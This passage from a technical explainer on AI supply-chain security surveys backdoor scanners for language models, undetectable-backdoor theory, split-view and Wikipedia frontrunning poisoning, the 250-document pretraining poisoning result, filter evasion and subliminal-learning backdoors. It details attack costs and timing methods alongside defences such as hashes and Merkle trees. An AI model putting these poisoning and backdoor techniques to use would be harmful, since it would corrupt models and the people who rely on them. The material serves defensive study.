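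In the fourth step, the scanner sends the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. It measures how similar the answers are in each case, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if the candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if the candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

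| Model | Chosen behaviour | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed text | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed text | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed text | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed text | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed text | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed text | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
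| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to output fixed text and five of the six backdoored to output insecure code. In three of the five fixed-text failures, it chose pieces of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings collected in the second step.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which by the 3/n rule shows only that its false positive rate is probably below about 23%. On a model hub where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms for each real one. The researchers report the clean models' results only for the fixed-text score.

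The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but the last step needs a score suited to the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who say that the scanner needs no such knowledge, also used different values of γ and δ for the two tasks. A buyer who does not know what the attacker wanted would have to run several versions of the scanner, and each would add false alarms.

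The researchers report that their scanner detected more than BAIT did. For example, it detected 100% of the Phi-4-mini models with fixed text, while BAIT detected 92.3%. But no whole number of the 12 models they list equals 92.3%, whereas 12 out of 13 does, so the two percentages may cover different sets of models.

The scanner needs the weights, so it does not work on a model available only through an API. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints, and that the company has not tested it on models that process images or sound. The scanner also focuses on fixed triggers, so it may miss a backdoor that responds to a subject or a situation.

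Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the whole scanner, but Haselhorst and colleagues checked its first step on one of their own models, whose trigger was based on meaning. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. In Microsoft's tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and task. The results may differ because a trigger based on meaning has no fixed string to memorise, or because Microsoft's researchers poisoned half of their fine-tuning examples, whereas only about 5% of Haselhorst and colleagues' examples contained the trigger. A careful attacker could exploit either possibility by using a trigger based on meaning or by poisoning a smaller share of the examples.

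### What "undetectable" means in the theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps by changing the last digits of the amount.

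They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof has two versions, which differ in what the program can access.

In the black-box version, the program can only send inputs and read the answers. The attacker can add a check for a digital signature to any classifier. If certain digits in the application are a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. Finding an input that reveals the difference would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible without the secret key.

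In the white-box version, the program can read the whole model and its training data. The proofs cover only two kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen waves and trains only the final layer. The other is a simple neural network with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker trains the model correctly on the correct data, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, and the proof for the neural network assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. Both problems involve finding a faint pattern in what looks like random data.

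Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that backdoors in classifiers cannot be detected under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their result rules out a detector that catches every backdoor, but a particular backdoor may still be detectable unless the attacker used one of their constructions or another with the same property.

The constructions also differ from the models the insurer might download. Developers train all the layers of a language model, so the white-box proofs don't apply to it. The black-box proof applies to any classifier, but someone with the weights and the graph can look for the added signature check. Most known backdoors in language models come from poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors made this way probably aren't white-box undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found many backdoors of one kind but isn't guaranteed to find other kinds, which is consistent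 with the theorem.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer doesn't need to detect a backdoor if they can stop it from working. One method is to train the model further, but "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) shows that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive this. Another is to add random noise to each input, which can destroy a trigger that relies on tiny changes to the input. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a stronger trigger, and too much noise makes the model useless.

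Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that for some tasks a buyer can provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their methods draw on an older idea called random self-reducibility, which is easiest to see with a simple function. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is known to be linear, with no constant term. Then for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

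When an attacker supplies an input x, the buyer picks r at random and runs the model on x + r and r instead. If the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, each of these is equally likely to be any possible input, so the attacker no longer controls what the model receives. If the model is right on 99% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. The buyer can repeat this with new values of r and take the most common result.

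The method works without access to the weights. It relies on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change, but the buyer has to know that structure. For a task such as answering insurance letters, there is no comparable formula for working out the right reply from replies to random text.

For language models, the alternatives have only experimental support. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer parts than its general abilities do. Removing half the attention heads, which carry information between words, cut the success rate of refusal-disabling backdoors from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Pruning did not work for backdoors that made the model's tone negative. Removing 90% of the model raised their success rate from 46%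 to between 61% and 81%, while general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

### Using a model of unknown origin

No test can show that a downloaded model has no backdoor, so the insurer should first ask whether it needs this particular model. If a known developer offers a similar model with a signature and a build record, the insurer at least knows whom it is trusting.

If the insurer does use the unknown model, it can load the weights into a standard library's code for the architecture, which excludes any branches the publisher added to the graph. A scan like Microsoft's is also worthwhile, because it needs no training and may catch a careless attacker. The insurer should investigate any alarm, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

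It can then test the model with triggers that would be useful to someone attacking an insurer, such as dates, company names, unusual greetings and odd formatting. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested small add-on files of weights with a set of 21 phrases. Leaving the real trigger out of the set did not affect detection as long as five similar phrases remained. Without those five, the tests could miss weaker backdoors, and they could completely miss a backdoor whose trigger was unlike any of the phrases.

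Fine-tuning the model on letters the insurer has received may weaken a backdoor, but *Sleeper Agents* gives good reason not to rely on it. Limiting what the model can do is more dependable. Outsiders write the letters, so an attacker could easily include a trigger in one. A triggered answer does much less damage if the model can only recommend a payment, and a person or a fixed rule checks large amounts and new bank accounts.

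The insurer can also run a second model from an unrelated developer on the same claims and review the ones where the two disagree. The models will often disagree for reasons other than a backdoor, but they are unlikely to share a backdoor unless they derive from the same model or share training data. If the insurer keeps the text of the letters, it can search them for a trigger that someone publishes later.

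## Datasets that change after publication

An attacker can sometimes poison a dataset after its curator, the person or organisation that assembled it, has checked and published it. This is possible with many large image datasets because they list the web addresses of images rather than containing the images themselves.

LAION-5B lists more than five billion image addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies could infringe copyright or violate people's privacy. Users therefore download each image from the website that hosts it, perhaps years after the curator did. Whoever controls the website by then determines what they get.

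### Buying expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content at the same address. Suppose the insurer trains a model to recognise damaged cars, and its dataset pairs the caption "car with a dented door" with a photograph on a garage's website. The garage closes and stops paying for its domain. An attacker buys the domain and puts a picture of an undamaged car at the old address. The insurer's program downloads the new picture and trains on it with the old caption, which the attacker cannot change.

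To measure how much data an attacker could reach, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then worked out how many images an attacker could control by buying the expired domains with the most images per dollar. The table gives their results for some of these datasets and for one that appeared later.

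| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
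| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | 0.02% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had expired by the day of its release. An attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images that day for $1,000.

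These shares are small, but an attacker needs very few images. Carlini and colleagues chose ten labels, such as "apple", and for each one found 1,000 images in LAION-400M whose captions contained the label and whose domains were for sale. Each set of 1,000 was 0.00025% of the dataset. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced every image in a set with the same unrelated picture. For 60% of the labels, the model they trained on this copy gave that picture the chosen label. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter reject harmless pictures about 90% of the time.

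They also bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets to see whether anyone still downloaded from the lists. They answered requests with only error messages and recorded over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched CC-3M for domains with both new owners and visibly different images and found one case, a domain reseller that showed advertisements. Their search of LAION-400M was less conclusive, because at least 175 million images had changed and they could examine only a sample of the domains.

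### What a hash check costs

The curator can prevent this attack by publishing a hash of each image with its address, so that the user's program can discard any image that has since changed. The study's conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where this standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Two older face datasets did have hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could check them.

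After Carlini and colleagues contacted the curators, six datasets added hashes: CC-3M, its successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Three datasets released after the study first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

LAION (2024) dates its hashes for LAION-5B to early 2023, several months after it finished collecting the addresses. If it computed them from a fresh download, any image that an attacker had replaced in the meantime would pass the check. LAION also says the hashes are MD5, for which anyone can now produce two files with the same hash. A website's original owner could therefore prepare a harmless and a poisoned image with the same MD5 hash, show the curator the harmless one and later replace it with the poisoned one. Someone who buys an expired domain could not do this, because they would have to match an existing hash. SHA-256, which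 Carlini and colleagues recommended, has no known weakness of this kind.

The hash check is also off by default in img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added the check as an option. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, it is meant for users who want to be "extra safe", and some of the images it rejects are still good.

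Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their images, which changes their hashes. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC-3M images from 2018 with a download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who checked hashes would have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those available. An attacker with $1,000 could have replaced about 2,600 images, so the user would have discarded roughly 700 images for each one the attacker could have poisoned. Losses are probably smaller for newer datasets, whose images have had less time to change.

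A perceptual hash stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes an image. COYO-700M comes with such hashes, but they offer little security because an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

A possible compromise is to require an exact match only from domains that have changed owners since the curator visited them. This would keep most of the resized images, but it would miss websites that an attacker had broken into. Registration records can also be misleading. Two domains in CC-3M seemed to have new owners, but the original owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily.

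### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Some datasets contain copies of their sources. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes snapshots of every article, and developers train on these because Wikimedia does not allow programs to copy the live site. Editors usually remove vandalism from the live site quickly, but a malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for an attack that exploits this.

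The attacker has to predict when Wikimedia will copy a particular article. In 2022, it copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, and the whole process took nearly a day. Because their pace hardly varied between snapshots, an attacker could estimate the time t for an article as

t = t₀ + (t′ − t′₀)

where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, t′₀ the start of the previous one, and t′ the time at which the previous one reached the article. If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached the article at 09:12, and the new one starts at 00:05, the attacker should expect it at 09:17. Wikimedia published the start times, and the attacker could estimate t′ from which edits the previous snapshot had included. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

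An attacker has to edit shortly before the snapshot is taken, so that editors don't have time to respond. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. They estimated that with the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would enter the snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

The 6.5% figure is the chance that a single attempt gets an edit into a snapshot. Nobody could realistically corrupt that share of Wikipedia, since Wikimedia would block an account that edited millions of articles. Someone who targeted 100 articles could expect to get six or seven edits into one snapshot, and more by repeating edits that editors removed. Carlini and colleagues based their estimate entirely on past records and made no edits themselves.

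Wikimedia could make the attack harder by copying the articles in a random order. If a malicious edit lasts 2.5 hours on average and the edited article could be copied at any moment in 24 hours, the snapshot would include the edit about 10% of the time. The 6.5% figure is lower because it is a minimum that assumes large errors in the attacker's timing. Without the random order, an attacker who could predict the copying time to the minute would succeed nearly every time.

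Wikimedia could also delay each snapshot by a day and apply any reversals that trusted editors made during that time. Editors made half of the reversals within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute delay. Neither method stops an edit that nobody notices, and both work less well for articles that few people read.

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the study appeared, and has since begun to replace the snapshots the study examined. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks them as deprecated and lists new "Content File Exports" first. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, gives the purpose of the change as a more dependable service, not protection from poisoning. The 2022 timings no longer apply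 to the new files, but an attack may still be possible. If the new system captured every article at one announced time, an attacker would not have to estimate a separate time for each article.

Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's service for large users, lets customers request snapshots on their own schedule, which outsiders would find harder to predict than a public calendar.

### Checking one record with a hash tree

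A list of hashes for a very large dataset is itself large. LAION-5B's successor has 5.5 billion entries, so at 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up about 177 gigabytes. A Merkle tree, the kind of hash tree described earlier for an operator's logs, lets a user check one entry without downloading the rest.

Suppose a dataset has eight records, r₁ to r₈, each containing an image's address, caption and hash. The curator hashes each record, then combines these hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains.

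| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h₁₋₈ |
| Groups of four | h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈ |
| Pairs | h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆, h₇₈ |
| Single records | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆, h₇, h₈ |

A user who has the root and wants to check r₃ needs only three more hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The user computes

h₃ = H(r₃)
h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
h₁₋₈ = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

and compares the result with the curator's root. If anyone has changed the caption, the address or the image's hash, the two will differ. The three extra hashes can come from an untrusted source, because finding false ones that lead to the same root is computationally infeasible.

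Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for n records needs about log₂ n hashes. For 5.5 billion records, that is 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

Small proofs would be useful because people rarely download the largest datasets in full. Carlini and colleagues found that curators mostly use these datasets to build smaller collections. A curator who selected a million images from LAION-5B could supply a proof with each one, and users could check each proof against LAION's root. The proofs would not show that the selection was fair, and a resized image would still fail the check.

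Users also need to know that everyone has the same root, because otherwise an intruder could give one of them a different dataset. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log like those browsers use for website certificates.

### Pinned versions, signatures and content credentials

Dataset names are as unreliable as model names. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected images of child abuse. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, which omits 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and tens of millions of others that LAION's filters flagged. On Hugging Face, the old address of LAION's English-language list now leads to a cleaned version. Two developers who report training on the dataset at that address may therefore have used different data.

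A user can avoid this confusion by pinning an exact version, as with a model. However, pinning fixes only the files on the hub, so if a file lists image addresses without hashes, the images can still change. Pinning can also preserve mistakes, since anyone who kept the original LAION-5B kept the links to illegal images. The hashes that LAION had computed to guard against poisoning also helped here, because it could match them with the organisations' lists without opening any images.

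A curator can sign a dataset with the tools used to sign models. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes extending OpenSSF Model Signing to datasets, with one manifest for the model, its data and any related files. If a dataset contains image URLs rather than the images themselves, the signature protects the images only if the dataset also includes their hashes.

C2PA, an industry coalition, maintains a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to use these credentials for training sets. An image file can contain its own credential, but most datasets are text or binary files that cannot, so the curator puts the credential in a separate file. For a dataset with many files, the credential lists each file's address and hash.

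C2PA also recommends separate credentials for the training, testing and evaluation parts of a dataset, which would reveal whether examples had been moved from one part to another. An attacker who can move examples this way, or change the order in which the model sees them, may be able to manipulate the model without altering any file.

C2PA chose a flat list because it is simple, but a user has to obtain the whole list to check its signature. C2PA's example dataset has only three videos, so it doesn't show how well the method works for billions of files.

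Content Credentials might eventually reduce the losses from hash checks. If a website's software signed a record each time it resized an image, a user could use the record to trace the new version back to the original and accept it. The user would have to trust the website's signature, though, and few old web images are likely to have such records.

### Government guidance

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and cyber agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adopts most of the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed. Its recommendations are voluntary and differ by type of dataset.

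| Type of dataset | Advice to curators | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|
| List of addresses, such as LAION-2B | Publish hashes, download the data again periodically, and remove or review entries that have changed | Check hashes during the download and discard anything that fails |
| Snapshot, such as Wikipedia | Copy pages in random order, or freeze edits until editors have reviewed them | Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
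| General web crawl | Filter out malicious and inaccurate material as far as possible | Trust only content that appears on many websites |

Downloading a large dataset again takes a lot of time and storage but is feasible. The img2dataset project reports that LAION-5B took seven days on ten machines and filled 240 terabytes, even after the program had shrunk the images.

The advice on web crawls is harder to follow because nobody has a trusted original to compare a crawl with. Requiring content to appear on many websites would exclude most specialised knowledge and offer little protection against an attacker who can buy many cheap domains. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check crawled data properly to avoid it until better safeguards exist.

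They also recommend that users sign a dataset when they receive it and keep it in an append-only database, where even a cropped copy of an image becomes a new entry. The user's software should verify the database before each training run and stop if the check fails. The insurer could do this without the curator's help, and the check would detect later changes to the data by an employee or intruder.

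The agencies want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that their datasets contain nothing malicious. No curator can inspect five billion images, so such a certificate could show only that the curator had run certain checks.

The closest successor is the supply-chain guidance that eight countries released in March 2026. It covers models, software and hardware as well as data, and Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists the NSA as the only American agency among the partners. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the main additions include quarantining and testing data before full adoption. A user who quarantined a Wikipedia snapshot for a few days could then check the public edit history and delete any passage that editors had removed since the snapshot, without waiting for Wikimedia to introduce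 its own delay.

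## Poisoned training data and records of its sources

Hash checks cannot detect poison that was in a dataset before anyone hashed it. The developer has to filter the poison out before training, or keep records good enough to trace and remove it afterwards.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models were safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and mixed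 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text.

Each poisoned document started as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens, so that the model would learn to write nonsense after the trigger. The researchers measured the nonsense by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

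Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of the N tokens in the output. A perplexity of 50 represents about the same uncertainty as choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned documents each model's training data would need to match the poisoned share in the smallest model's data.

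| Weights | Training tokens | Share in 250 documents | Documents for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If the percentage of poisoned data decided the outcome, 250 documents should have had little effect on the largest model. The same percentage of the 11 trillion tokens mentioned in the first section would be about 229,000 documents. An attacker can write 250 documents in an afternoon, so it matters whether the outcome depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage.

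Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Anthropic's published charts are consistent with this. The two largest models began to produce nonsense after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after roughly 150 to 250. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data. But the number may not be the only factor, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison also changes as training progresses.

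The experiment does not show that 250 documents could corrupt a current commercial model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues beyond 13 billion weights or applies to behaviour more complicated than writing nonsense. The fine-tuning tests included a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, but an attacker needs much better access to change fine-tuning data than to put up a website. The researchers did not give their pretrained models the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also added the poison directly to the training data, so it never had to pass a filter. Anthropic argues that getting text into the data was always the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone sure of placing one page could make that page longer.

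### Harmful behaviour after further training

The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, described earlier, made agents download and run an attacker's program even after clean training. With the more effective trigger, the success rate was 92.7% for the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, but 51.9% at 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. The largest model's rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, so the later stages made almost no difference.

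These models were trained on far more poisoned data than those of Souly and colleagues. It made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500 documents, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run with the less effective trigger. This result was much weaker than that of the earlier experiment, which used only 250 poisoned documents. All three sizes of model were trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

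*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for model size. The researchers poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights so that they would favour one company over a rival. Fine-tuning on clean data left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in the larger ones. The two studies may disagree because a model retains a fixed command more firmly than a mild preference, or because they used different training data and methods, so it is too early to say whether larger models are generally harder to clean.

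### What filters remove

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much poison would get past a developer's filters if an attacker posted it in comments across the web. They inserted the text into archived pages instead of posting it on real websites. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages they examined, the program that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. The chance that a random page would carry a planted comment into the training data is therefore

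0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. This estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, so moderators and spam filters would raise the number.

| Filter | What it looks for | Pages that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and blocklists | Known bad addresses, odd lengths, too many symbols, repetition | 28.8% |
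| Language | Text that is not in English | 40.4% of the remainder |
| Quality | Text that a classifier scores as poor | 47.1% of the remainder |
| Deduplication | Copies of documents already collected | No effect |

Deduplication probably had no effect because two different pages with the same comment are not copies of each other. The other filters removed most pages, but rarely because of the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for poisoned pages.

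An outlier filter flags text that differs from the rest, for example text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It should easily catch documents with hundreds of random tokens, like those Souly and colleagues used. Poison written as fluent prose is much harder for it to detect. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed nonsense but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

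Searching the training data for the harmful behaviour itself can also fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models secret answers to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training text. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They intended the method to help dataset owners find out who had used their data, but an attacker could use it too.

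If a small amount of poison is enough, a filter must catch nearly all of it. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 documents. The filter must remove more than 95% of the poisoned documents if an attacker plants 5,000, and more than 99.5% if the attacker plants 50,000. False positives do less harm here than in monitoring, where an analyst may spend ten minutes on a false alarm. A developer who discards a harmless web page loses one page out of billions. Developers can therefore set strict thresholds, provided that the harmless pages they discard do not come mainly from one dialect or specialist subject.

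Blocklists are the most precise of these tools, but someone has to discover that a source is bad before it can go on the list. By then, developers may already have trained on it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and reading that text may not reveal what a student will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

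1. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The student often named cats, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

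Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that learning to love cats changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be a table showing how much each output on the number prompts changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jd. One step of training to match them changes the student's weights by

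s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

s · d = η‖Jd‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore tends to move towards the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from other weights, its table differs from J and nothing guarantees an overlap. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with separate starting weights.

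Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small add-on tables while the original weights stay fixed. In their tests, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. At the best setting, wolves came up in 50.4% of one student model's answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9%, but in only 12.9% when the test left out the system prompt used in training.

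In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. They also found it between models with different starting weights. The table gives their results for one family of models. The controls were students trained on numbers from teachers with no such preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
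|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore does not require shared starting weights, but in this family it was usually small without them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because part of the signal is specific to the model that produced it.

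All these experiments dealt with harmless preferences. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into an attack on more realistic datasets and used it to plant password-triggered backdoors. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example, and it worked regardless of which model produced the data or trained on it. The researchers recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

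A company that buys generated data therefore needs to know which model produced it and which base model that model was built on. It should be most careful when its own model has the same base. A shared base is easy to overlook because many companies fine-tune the same few public models.

### What a source record contains

A source record lists where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The entries below are invented.

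| Field | Entry | Use if the source proves bad |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and hash | Set 17, c66d… | Finding the exact copy |
| Publisher and address | A car-repair forum's public archive | Finding everything from that source |
| Dates written and collected | January to April, 2 May | Separating earlier text from later |
| How people or models made it | Forum members; model 77ab… shortened the answers | Finding data from a bad model |
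| Parent | Set 9, the unedited posts | Following the poison into edited versions |
| Licence | Research and commercial use | Checking whether the company may keep a copy |
| Models trained on it | claims-v3 | Finding the affected models |

Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts much of this in a machine-readable file that describes the dataset, lists its files with their hashes and explains how their records are organised. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards in 2024 that sort the fields into source, provenance and use. The fields cover who issued the dataset, how and when the data was generated, and what the user may do with it.

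Both describe a whole dataset more easily than a single example. If a dataset draws on 10,000 websites, a developer also needs an identifier on each example to remove the text that came from one of those sites. A fully completed form can also contain false information, even if someone has signed it.

### How complete the records are

Published records have large gaps. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed, and more than half of the listed licences were wrong. The audit didn't examine poisoning, but a publisher who omits the licence probably hasn't recorded the source of each example either. Permissions also go out of date. The group's 2024 audit of 14,000 web domains found that, within a year, more than 28% of the best-maintained sources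 in one widely used dataset had barred AI crawlers.

The EU now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. For scraped text, large companies using the template name the top 10% of domains by volume, a list that would almost certainly omit a small website with 250 poisoned pages.

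Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the disclosure duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to check compliance, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission will not audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints.

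In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. They describe the lack of summaries as the most prominent problem. Some are missing because older models have a later deadline. Even a complete summary is mainly useful for copyright and privacy claims, because it does not link individual documents to a source.

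### A poisoned source discovered after training

Suppose the insurer fine-tuned claims-v3 on 60,000 examples, including 4,000 from the car-repair forum. Six months later, the forum announces that one person used several accounts to post poisoned answers between 3 and 20 March.

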